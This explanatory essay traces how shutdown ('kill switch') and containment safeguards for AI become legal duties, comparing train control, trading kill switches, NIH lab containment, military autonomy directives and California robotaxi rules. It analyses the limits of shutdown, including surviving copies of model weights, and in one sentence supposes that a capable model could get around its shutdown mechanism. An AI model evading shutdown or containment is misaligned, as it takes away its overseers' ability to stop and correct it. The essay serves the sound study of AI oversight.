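# How shutdown mechanisms and containment become legal requirements for AI systems

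## What shutdown and containment are, and how a safety practice becomes binding

Shutdown and containment are two ways to limit the harm a machine can do. Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from running, by any technical means. Containing it means keeping it in a restricted environment so that it cannot act on outside systems. Both ideas are much older than AI. Power presses have stop buttons, nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading.

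Safeguards such as shutdown and containment often begin as good engineering practice and become legal duties later, sometimes decades later. This change is now under way for AI systems, through a few laws in force, a larger number of bills and many company promises. Politicians and the press usually call these safeguards a "kill switch", a term that covers measures ranging from blocking one customer to destroying every copy of a model.

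### What a provider can stop

A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on a company's own servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running those weights to produce answers is called inference. *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (The Indian Express, 2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because the machines that run inference sit in many data centres with their own backup systems.

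*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what such a provider can do once a released model turns out to be dangerous. The table draws on that list and adds halting training, which the paper leaves out because it covers only released models.

| Action | What the provider does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Filters out particular prompts or answers | The model, for every other request |
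| Suspend accounts | Blocks some users, or everyone outside an approved list | The model, for everyone else |
| Throttle | Caps prompts, calls to outside software, users or applications | The whole system, at a lower volume |
| Disable one capability | Removes web browsing, for example, or customers' ability to retrain the model | The model, with its other abilities |
| Stop inference | Withdraws the model from all users, or cuts power to its servers | Training runs, and any program the model has already started on someone else's machine |
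| Halt training | Stops the computation that is producing or improving a model | Every version already released |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version in place of the current one | The earlier version, with any flaw the two share |

Stopping inference does not permanently disable a model. A company can withdraw a model from the market and go on using it internally. If it cuts the power, the weights stay in storage and the model can start again when the power returns. Only destroying the data and systems behind a model, which O'Brien and colleagues call decommissioning, rules out a restart, and only if no copy survives elsewhere. They also list a moratorium, under which the model stays off until an independent reviewer approves its return. If a company rolls back to an older version, that version may have the same defect, so they allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

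The milder actions exist because a full shutdown can harm people who depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies rely on would do more harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt its customers' work overnight. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, the provider caps prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

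### Containment

Containment restricts what a model can reach without shutting it down. Suppose an engineer wants to test whether a model can break into computers. She gives it a simulated network to attack and cuts or tightly filters every connection from that network to the internet. The model runs at full speed and can take any action inside the network, but if the barriers hold, it cannot reach a real computer. Weaker forms of containment suit models that customers already use. O'Brien and colleagues mention limits on the outside tools a model may use and on its freedom to define new actions for itself.

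Containment prevents an AI system from having outside effects, while shutdown ends them, and either can be used without the other. Containment has to be in place before anything goes wrong, but it works even if nobody notices the trouble. Shutdown requires an automatic trigger or a person who notices the problem and decides to act, and it cannot recall an email the system has already sent. A serious containment failure can also make shutdown ineffective, because once thieves have copied the model's weights or the developer has published them, the provider can shut down only its own copies.

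(Cybersecurity staff also speak of "containing" an incident, by which they mean limiting its spread. A throttle or a blocked account counts as containment in that loose sense and not in the narrower one.)

Chemical plants need both safeguards. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US regulation in force, requires employers to inspect and test both the tanks and pressure vessels that contain a substance and the emergency shutdown systems that stop the process. Both requirements are in the same paragraph of the rule, which appears in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

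### Routes to binding force

A company is free to drop a safeguard unless something outside the company binds it to keep the safeguard. The weakest such constraint is a voluntary pledge, a public promise that damages the company's reputation if broken but usually has few other consequences. Competition weakens these pledges, and a pledge to shut down a model is least reliable when rivals would keep theirs on the market. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that pulls a risky model in that situation may fall behind.

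Technical standards are specifications, usually written by industry committees. They too are voluntary at first, but an agency can make one legally binding. Rockford Systems' *Mechanical Power Press Safety*, a vendor's short history, traces the American press standard, ANSI B11.1, to 1922. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, based its binding press rule on a version of that standard. The committee had updated the standard for the tenth time by 2009, but the rule has hardly changed. The chemical rule likewise still cited the 1962 edition of a petroleum test method in August 2026.

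Drafters can avoid the freezing by referring to general practice. The same chemical rule requires employers to document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The duty then changes as the practice changes, and the parties have to argue about what the practice is.

A contract can make a safety practice binding on those who sign it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write shutdown and the milder restrictions into their terms with customers, who then accept in advance that access may stop. These terms give the developer a right to shut the system down. The developer has a duty to do so, or to be able to, only if the other party negotiates for one. A large buyer or a public funder can do that by making its money conditional on the safeguard. A licence can also make a practice binding, because the holder needs the licence to operate.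 *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes licences that stay valid only while the holder complies with regulations, with penalties for anyone who operates without one.

A bill is not binding until it becomes law, however much support it has. It then applies even to companies that never agreed to it. Legislators often set the aim and leave the technical details to an agency. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how Congress did this for chemical plants, with a 1990 statute that directed the Department of Labor to write accident rules through OSHA, which issued them in 1992. Agency rules can still leave wide gaps. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller notes that OSHA has no comprehensive regulation on emergency stops, only rules for particular machines and a general duty to keep workers safe.

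### Negligence and *The T.J. Hooper*

Negligence law can make a safety practice binding without a legislature or agency. A person who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care has to pay for it, and a court decides afterwards what care was reasonable. A company's obvious defence is that it followed standard industry practice. The classic American case against that defence is *The T.J. Hooper*, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932), which concerned tugboats.

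In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The owners of the coal argued in the trial court, the Southern District of New York (1931), that the tugs were unseaworthy because, among other things, they had no effective radio sets to pick up weather forecasts.

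The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had received the morning forecast or its equivalent. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like it. Both tugs had radios on board, but these belonged to the masters personally and did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

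Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Court of Appeals, accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but not always, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that courts make the final decision about what care is required, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the tugs liable.

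That sentence goes further than the facts of the case, though people tend to quote it as the holding. Hand observed that there was "no custom at all" about receiving sets, since some tugs had them and others did not. The court therefore imposed a precaution that the industry had not generally adopted, which is a smaller step than overruling a settled practice. The legal ground was the unseaworthiness of the tugs, but courts have since cited the opinion far beyond shipping for the point that industry norms do not settle what is reasonable, as recently as 2023 in a Wisconsin case against Caterpillar. A federal statute on ships' radio already existed, but it concerned transmitters for calling help, and Hand gave it no weight.

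Radio sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court could trace the loss directly to their absence. Someone suing an AI company over a missing shutdown mechanism would probably have to show, similarly, that the mechanism was available at a tolerable cost and that using it would have prevented the harm. The causal link would be the difficult part to prove if the damage took only minutes. A court can rule only after a loss, when somebody sues.

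### Design, performance and management rules

Regulators who act in advance have to choose what to prescribe. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, action or results stage of a firm's work.

A design rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, prescribes a device or a step. OSHA's current power-press rule (in the eCFR) requires a red stop control on presses with a certain type of clutch. A brief push must immediately release the clutch and apply the brake, and the control must override every other control on the machine. An inspector can check most of these requirements in a minute.

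A performance rule sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, contains an example. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), it would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down covered systems. The required result is an ability rather than an absence of harm, so the rule is narrower than a limit on pollution. Performance rules also vary widely in precision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* uses the term for both numerical targets and bare principles, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise notes that writers have used "performance-based" for regulation by principle. A duty to stop a model within sixty seconds and a duty to be able to stop it adequately would both qualify, but an inspector could check only the first by timing the shutdown.

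Management rules require the firm to plan. Under OSHA's process safety rule, an employer must write operating procedures that state the conditions for an emergency shutdown and assign the shutdown to qualified operators. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and retrain the operators at least every three years. The employer, not OSHA, sets the temperature or pressure at which the operator has to act, based on its own study of what could go wrong in the plant.

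Coglianese and Lazer think this approach works best where firms differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring results, but they concede that it doesn't make clear what good management is. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits these conditions. They say general-purpose models serve too many purposes and change too fast for a fixed design or uniform test, so the law should require companies to monitor their own systems. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can still face the standard test for brakes.

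Stopping a hosted model looks more like the brakes than the general case, because the act is much the same whether customers were using the model to write code or plan holidays. The variety of uses is therefore a weak objection to a performance rule on shutdown. It is a much stronger objection to any fixed rule about when to stop, and a written plan seems better suited to that decision.

### The duty to be able to stop, and the order to stop

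A shutdown-capability duty requires a company to keep the technical means of stopping a system, whether or not anyone ever uses them. A shutdown order is an instruction from a public authority to stop, restrict or withdraw a particular system. A company with a working switch may never receive an order, and an authority with the legal power may order a stop even where no rule required a switch. In that second case, whether the company can comply depends on what its engineers happen to have built.

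The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to set up a shutdown mechanism and would separately empower the Department of Homeland Security to have systems shut off, the Indian Express reports. An order need not mean a complete stop, since ITPro reports that the bill also provides for throttling and suspension. According to the summary of Frazier (2026), *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier finds it unclear who would activate the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Those questions are mostly about shutdown orders, and a legislature could clearly require companies to have a shutdown mechanism without answering them.

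### Why a rule arrives when it does

A safeguard can exist for years before it becomes compulsory. The best-known account in political science of when such changes happen is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely independent processes. People come to see certain conditions as problems. Specialists develop solutions and keep circulating them, often long before any politician wants them. Politics shifts with elections, public moods and changes of personnel. Major change becomes likely when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who already have a solution then hurry to attach it to the current problem, so the proposal that passes may be the one that was ready rather than the one that fits best. Critics have complained,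 with some justice, that the theory is better at explaining windows after they open than at predicting them.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which can open a policy window. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effect on policy varied a good deal, depending partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them. The chemical rule seems to have followed such an event. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and Coglianese and Lazer report that American regulators then began to look for new ways to prevent such accidents. The statute still took six years and OSHA's rule eight. The order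 of events is weak evidence of cause, because a proposal may have been circulating before the disaster and might have passed without it. Better evidence would be a rule whose terms address the particular failure, or drafters who cite the event as their reason.

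## Earlier cases: train control, trading systems and laboratory containment

American railroads, securities firms and biology laboratories knew how to stop or confine something dangerous before any authority required it. The railroads' requirement became law five weeks after a collision that killed 25 people. Securities firms had already been subject to a requirement for about a year when a software fault cost one of them more than $460 million. Biologists accepted containment rules in 1976 without any accident. These cases offer a rough test of how much a focusing event, such as an accident, contributes to the adoption of a rule, and of what the rule then achieves.

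### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically brakes a train when its crew is about to violate a limit, such as a red signal or a speed restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* describes PTC as a backup that can intervene when the crew operates the train improperly, and notes that PTC systems differ widely in how much control they can take.

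On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on on a single track near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. One engineer had driven past the siding where his written order told him to wait, most probably because he misinterpreted a hand signal and never read the order. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents but cannot make rules. Its report, *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), noted that the line had no automatic control to stop a train from running past its meeting point. It recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which makes rules, study the feasibility of requiring such a control if Congress gave it the additional authority then under discussion. The control became compulsory almost forty years later.

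NTSB (2021) counts Darien as the first of 154 accidents it investigated that PTC could have prevented, and says it called for the technology for more than 50 years. That overstates the 1970 report, which asked only for a study. In October 2008 the board's acting chairman put the figure at 30 years (NTSB, 2008). By 1990, PTC was on the board's first list of most wanted safety improvements.

The FRA objected to the cost of PTC. In 1997 it asked an advisory committee to examine the technology, and the committee estimated that equipping the largest railroads would cost between $1.2 billion and $7.8 billion over 20 years, while preventing accidents would save roughly $500 million to $850 million. Congress paid about $40 million towards prototypes. In 2005 the FRA issued a performance standard for PTC but declined to require railroads to install it, because the direct safety benefits could not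 justify a mandate. Meanwhile, fatal accidents continued. A 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, released chlorine gas and killed three people, and the NTSB called it "another in a long series" that PTC could have prevented.

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100 (NTSB, 2010). The engineer had been sending text messages. The NTSB named the lack of positive train control (PTC) as a contributing factor, since PTC would have stopped the train short of the signal. The PTC mandate became law on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. AP News (2024) gives the usual account, that Congress required PTC after Chatsworth.

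That account omits that the House and the Senate had each passed a bill with a PTC clause before the crash. The table compares those clauses, as the Congressional Research Service recorded them, with the text that Congress enacted.

| Version | Who had to install PTC | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 17 October 2007 | The largest freight railroads | End of 2014, with up to 24 months' extension | None |
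| Senate, 1 August 2008 | Railroads whose safety performance the Secretary of Transportation found inadequate | End of 2018, or earlier if the Secretary chose | None |
| Enacted, 16 October 2008 | The largest freight railroads and regular passenger railroads, on specified lines | End of 2015 | Civil penalties |

The Chatsworth crash probably affected the final bill. The House approved a merged text twelve days after the crash, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, carried a report that the PTC clause had become tougher because of it. The penalties are consistent with that report. The 2015 deadline is weaker evidence, because it falls between the dates in the House and Senate bills, so ordinary bargaining could have produced it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passes Rail Safety and Amtrak Bills* (2008), its chairman, Daniel Inouye, credited "years of bipartisan effort". Some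 mandate was likely even without the crash, which seems to have made it stricter and perhaps brought it sooner.

The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2008) gave railroads 18 months to submit a plan. The Secretary of Transportation had 90 days to approve or reject it, and had to review compliance every year. No system could enter service until the Secretary had certified it. The statute defined positive train control as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, incursions into work zones, and movements through a switch left in the wrong position. Systems also had to be interoperable, so that one railroad's locomotives would respond to the system on another's track. The statute left the choice of hardware to the railroads and the Federal Railroad Administration. Congress combined a performance rule with a management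 rule, as the previous section uses those terms, and added an approval step.

Most railroads missed the deadline. In *Positive Train Control*, published in September 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three more could give no date. The five that expected to be ready on their own tracks depended on neighbouring railroads that were not ready. According to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*, an attempt to extend the deadline had stalled after a fatal Amtrak crash in Philadelphia that May. The railroads then warned that without an extension they would probably have to stop traffic on major corridors.

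On 29 October 2015, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* explains that the department had to grant a further extension to any railroad that met the statutory criteria. For Amtrak and the largest freight railroads, one criterion was to have positive train control (PTC) running, or in an approved demonstration, on most of the territory or route miles that needed it. No extension could run past the end of 2020. The penalties of 2008 had therefore not been enough to keep the original deadline in place. Congress was unwilling to enforce it strictly because doing so would have disrupted the railroads' customers as well as the railroads.

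Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December, two days before the deadline, that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, across 41 railroads, with the help of about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans. AP News puts the total cost at roughly $15 billion, nearly twice the advisory committee's highest estimate, though the two figures may not cover the same work. The magazine Trains quotes an NTSB member's count of 305 deaths in the 154 preventable accidents, or about six a year. The FRA's arithmetic was defensible if one counts only deaths, but it leaves out the possibility of a much worse accident, such as a chlorine release in a city.

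Positive train control (PTC) does not prevent every collision. On 2 March 2024, a Norfolk Southern freight train in Pennsylvania ran into a stopped train on a line covered by PTC. The moving train had slowed to 13 miles per hour after a signal to proceed at restricted speed, which means slow enough to stop within half the distance the engineer can see. There was no stop signal to trigger the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the lack of PTC protection at restricted speed contributed to the crash, according to Trains' *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research* (2025). The mandate never covered some other track, and the NTSB has investigated a collision on a Union Pacific line that had neither PTC nor signals.

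### Kill switches in securities trading

A trading firm that loses control of its orders has two basic ways to regain it. It can block new orders before they leave the firm, and it can cancel orders that are waiting at an exchange but that nobody has accepted. Neither method reverses a completed trade, because the other party now has rights of its own. Both techniques are about as old as order books, and automation mainly changed how quickly a firm has to use them.

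The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made controls of this sort compulsory in its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2011. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. A firm therefore has some freedom in choosing its controls, but it may have to defend its choice afterwards.

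Knight Capital, an American broker, was subject to the rule when its systems failed on 1 August 2012. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, orders eligible for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail customers triggered a known defect in Knight's order router. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, and it kept sending millions of orders for about 45 minutes, by most accounts. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it did not want and was short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

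Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to order entry, so orders kept flowing after the firm had passed its own capital limits, while technology staff searched for the fault. An automatic link would have stopped the orders without waiting for staff to find the fault. A person with the authority to disconnect the router before the cause was known probably would have stopped them too.

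In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to Advisor.ca, the SEC said Knight had tried to comply largely by listing the controls it already had and checking that they worked as intended. The firm had given too little attention to what else could go wrong, including a malfunction in its router, and had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents. Its chief executive's annual certificate for 2012 did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

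The European Union imposed a more specific duty on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires such a firm to have "kill functionality", which means it must be able in an emergency to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at every trading venue where it has placed them. The requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*.

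The duty extends to orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, the firm's clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that record, it could cancel all its orders but could not single out those from one faulty program. Article 2 requires compliance staff either to have access to the switch themselves or to be in contact at all times with someone who does.

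The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was asked whether a firm had to integrate its systems so that a single button could cancel all orders in all asset classes. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) described the duty as an ability to pull any or all outstanding orders immediately from any or all venues. This is a strict performance rule, because "immediately" and "any or all" leave little room for interpretation.

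Article 12 alone would have helped Knight little. It covers unexecuted orders, and Knight's losses came from orders that other traders had already accepted. Cancelling the rest would have helped only briefly, because the router was still producing more. Blocking new orders is a separate function. Article 21 of the same regulation, for example, requires firms that lend clients their market access to be able to block or cancel those clients' orders automatically.

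The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because its own systems cannot do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a public authority has suspended trading. The third situation connects a shutdown-capability duty to something like a shutdown order, since an authority's decision to suspend trading can be carried out through a mechanism the law already requires.

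### Recombinant DNA and the NIH Guidelines

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often inside a bacterium. In the early 1970s, some scientists doing this research worried that a modified organism might escape and cause disease. They had two kinds of containment available: physical containment, which puts barriers between the organism and the outside world, and biological containment, which uses host organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Microbiologists had long used physical barriers when working with dangerous pathogens, before recombinant DNA research began.

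The rules for containing recombinant DNA research were not prompted by an accident. The Congressional Research Service (1982) traces them to a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which recommended an international conference on the risks. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and their final report proposed that each experiment should have physical and biological containment in proportion to its perceived risk. Eight years later, Talbot (1983) still described the risks as hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Asilomar shows that safety rules can be written without a disaster, but its circumstances were unusual because the people who understood the danger were asking for rules that would bind them.

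A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the proposal into rules. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, wrote later in 1976 that this took a year and a half of intensive work. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, announced the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, and the Federal Register published them on 7 July.

The Guidelines had four levels of physical containment. The National Library of Medicine describes the lowest, P1, as a laboratory with standard equipment and no special containment technology. The highest, P4, was a specially designed laboratory for work with potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, where researchers had to wear full protective equipment. The Guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. Researchers could therefore look up the containment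 a planned experiment needed without having to prove that the experiment was dangerous or safe.

Congress had not passed a statute on the subject, so NIH made compliance with the Guidelines a condition of its funding, as it still does. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research* (2026), compliance is mandatory for every institution that receives NIH funding for research of this kind. The head of each laboratory is responsible for compliance and must register the relevant experiments with the institution's biosafety committee. Some of the most sensitive experiments need approval from both the committee and NIH before they begin. Most of the daily supervision is therefore done by colleagues at the same institution, who know the work well but also have an interest in seeing it continue.

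A company that took no NIH money was outside this system and could run the same experiment at any level of containment that general safety law allowed. Federal officials looked for other ways to regulate such work. In November 1976, for instance, the Department of Transportation asked for public comment on whether its rules for shipping disease agents should cover recombinant DNA. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to extend the NIH rules to private laboratories but passed none of them. Later editions of the Guidelines encouraged companies to comply voluntarily.

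### How far these cases apply to AI

Of the three techniques, PTC was the least mature when the rules arrived. Before the mandate, the administration had told Congress that the technology was unproven, and the missed deadline showed it was partly right. But voluntary adoption had produced little more than pilot projects since Darien, so waiting for the technology to mature might have meant waiting indefinitely. Containment laboratories already existed, and NIH mainly had to decide which experiments belonged in them. In trading, the individual controls were simple, but it was hard to connect them and to get someone to use them in time.

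Stopping a hosted AI model is closest to the trading case, since the basic control already exists. It is still unclear whether the switch reaches every system the model runs on. It is also unclear whether anyone with the authority to use it would do so before understanding the fault, given that Knight Capital's staff spent the decisive minutes on diagnosis.

Compliance was easiest to observe on the railways. The FRA could count equipped route miles, certify each system and have a train approach a red signal to see whether it stopped. An inspector can examine the airlocks of a P4 laboratory, but cannot easily discover an experiment that a researcher failed to register. Checking that Knight's listed controls worked would have missed the fault in its router, because none of those controls covered it. An AI regulator could watch a provider switch off a hosted model, which would be good evidence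 that the switch worked but no evidence about copies the regulator did not know existed.

The comparison fails more seriously on the question of when a system should stop. A computer can check whether a signal is red or a capital limit has been exceeded, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Legislators could copy the railway statute's requirement for a stopping mechanism, but the statute would not help them decide what should trigger it. Even a mature system can fail to prevent an accident when the danger does not match its programmed trigger, as the Pennsylvania collision shows.

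AI models also differ from trains and trading orders in that they can be copied. A train is in one place, and an order sits at a known venue that can cancel it if the sender cannot. Model weights on a stranger's computer are more like an escaped microbe, which can multiply where nobody can recall it. The NIH Guidelines are therefore the best precedent for containment, since they apply before the experiment starts. Their enforcement method would work poorly for AI, however, because the 1976 Guidelines did not bind privately funded research, and private companies build most frontier models with private money.

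The railways took twelve years from statute to full operation of train control, and trains hardly changed in that time, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A capable model may also find a way around its shutdown mechanism while pursuing some other goal, a risk that train brakes do not pose. A shutdown test on one version may therefore be poor evidence about the next.

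## The first binding stop duties for AI: weapons, vehicles and the EU AI Act, 2012 to 2026

Train brakes and trading switches stop machines that follow fixed instructions. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required clear procedures for deactivating weapons that pick their own targets. That year California also passed a law requiring self-driving cars to have a mechanism for switching the automation off. In 2024 the European Union adopted a broader stop duty that covers AI systems in many fields, but no company has to comply before December 2027.

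### Directive 3000.09 and the "governable" principle

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires such a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. The weapon itself must therefore detect when it has run out of time or left its area, which makes the rule similar to the automatic train brake. The 2012 text mentioned only the time limit.

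The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", words that also appear in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). These procedures do not guarantee that someone can stop every attack. For example, an operator can't use one to switch off a drone's targeting software while an enemy is jamming the radio link. The directive has a separate category, operator-supervised weapons, for systems whose operators can intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but it also allows autonomous weapons outside that category.

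Supervised weapons can get an easier path to approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before they enter service. The second group verifies, among other things, that the deactivation procedures are clear. A supervised weapon can skip both reviews if it attacks only equipment and serves certain defensive purposes, such as protecting a base or a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack.

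Outsiders have trouble telling how the reviews work in practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. In January 2023 a department official declined to say whether any had gone through it since.

The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an AI program that attacks computer networks. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI in general. The fifth, "governable", commits the department to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The draft from an advisory committee, in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, called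 for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The final text does not specify whether a person or a program must be able to do this. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the department's AI centre, attributed most of the changes to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The 2023 directive applies the principles to AI in weapons.

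A directive binds the department's own personnel directly and weapons manufacturers only through their contracts. It is weaker than a statute mainly because the department can change it without Congress. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 one, and a successor could cancel the 2023 version. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the rule on ending attacks, so that rule would still apply, but senior officials would not have to check that a weapon meets it. No independent regulator inspects the weapons, and an internal policy like this normally gives nobody outside the department a right to sue.

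### The Cruise collision

California's rules bind private companies. The 2012 statute requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicle has an easily accessible mechanism for disengaging the automation, and that the vehicle can come to a complete stop if the automation fails and the operator does not take over. By 2023, companies were running taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat.

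On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and braked to a stop. Its software then misread the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, in particular by not showing it the footage of the taxi pulling over. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. On 26 October, it took its driverless cars off the road across the United States.

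The suspension was a shutdown order that the department issued under existing permit rules. Cruise could comply easily by parking its cars. The order came 22 days after the collision, so it could protect only other people. A stop button might not have helped the woman either, because the car had already stopped before it injured her further with a manoeuvre that its designers had meant as a safe response to a crash.

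### AB 1777 and its response times

Phil Ting, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 1777, a bill on driverless cars, in January 2024, three months after the collision. It became law on 27 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). Most of the law's duties concern getting driverless cars out of the way. These duties fit a complaint that San Francisco's fire department had been making since before the collision, that the cars blocked its crews, although the timing suggests that the Cruise collision also helped prompt the law. The statement from the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) presented the law as a precaution before such cars became "too commonplace".

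*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), whose text AGORA reproduces, applies to companies whose cars drive with no human operator inside. Its stop-related duties took effect on 1 July 2026.

| What the company must do | Time limit | What an inspector can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer its emergency telephone line with a human operator who can see where its cars are | 30 seconds | Time from the call to the answer |
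| Connect an official who uses the voice device in a car to such an operator | 30 seconds | Time from the request to the answer |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency message | 2 minutes | Time from the message to the company's instruction |
| Be able to immobilise a car, or move it as an official directs | None | Whether the operator can do it |

An inspector can test the first two duties with a telephone and a stopwatch. For the third, the official knows when the message went out, and the company's servers should show when the instruction did. These three duties are precise performance rules, and a company that takes three minutes has broken the law. The fourth duty most resembles a kill switch, but it has no deadline. An operator who answers in ten seconds and then needs five minutes to immobilise the car may still have complied.

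The two-minute limit is also narrow, because the law gives companies two minutes to direct a car to detour or leave but sets no deadline for the car to be gone. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported instead that companies must force a car to detour or leave within two minutes. A draft of the DMV's rules appeared to go further than the statute, and some commenters objected. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed and cut its definition back to the duty to "issue direction". The limit therefore applies only to the step that a company fully controls, and not to the time a car takes to turn round if it is stuck behind a fire engine.

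The department adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, connects them with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars run by Waymo, Cruise's former rival, blocked intersections. The power cut cannot have started the process, because the department had published its first draft in April 2025. But it does point to a weakness in testing a company with a single call. The company may answer in five seconds at a quiet time and still fail when hundreds of its cars need help at once.

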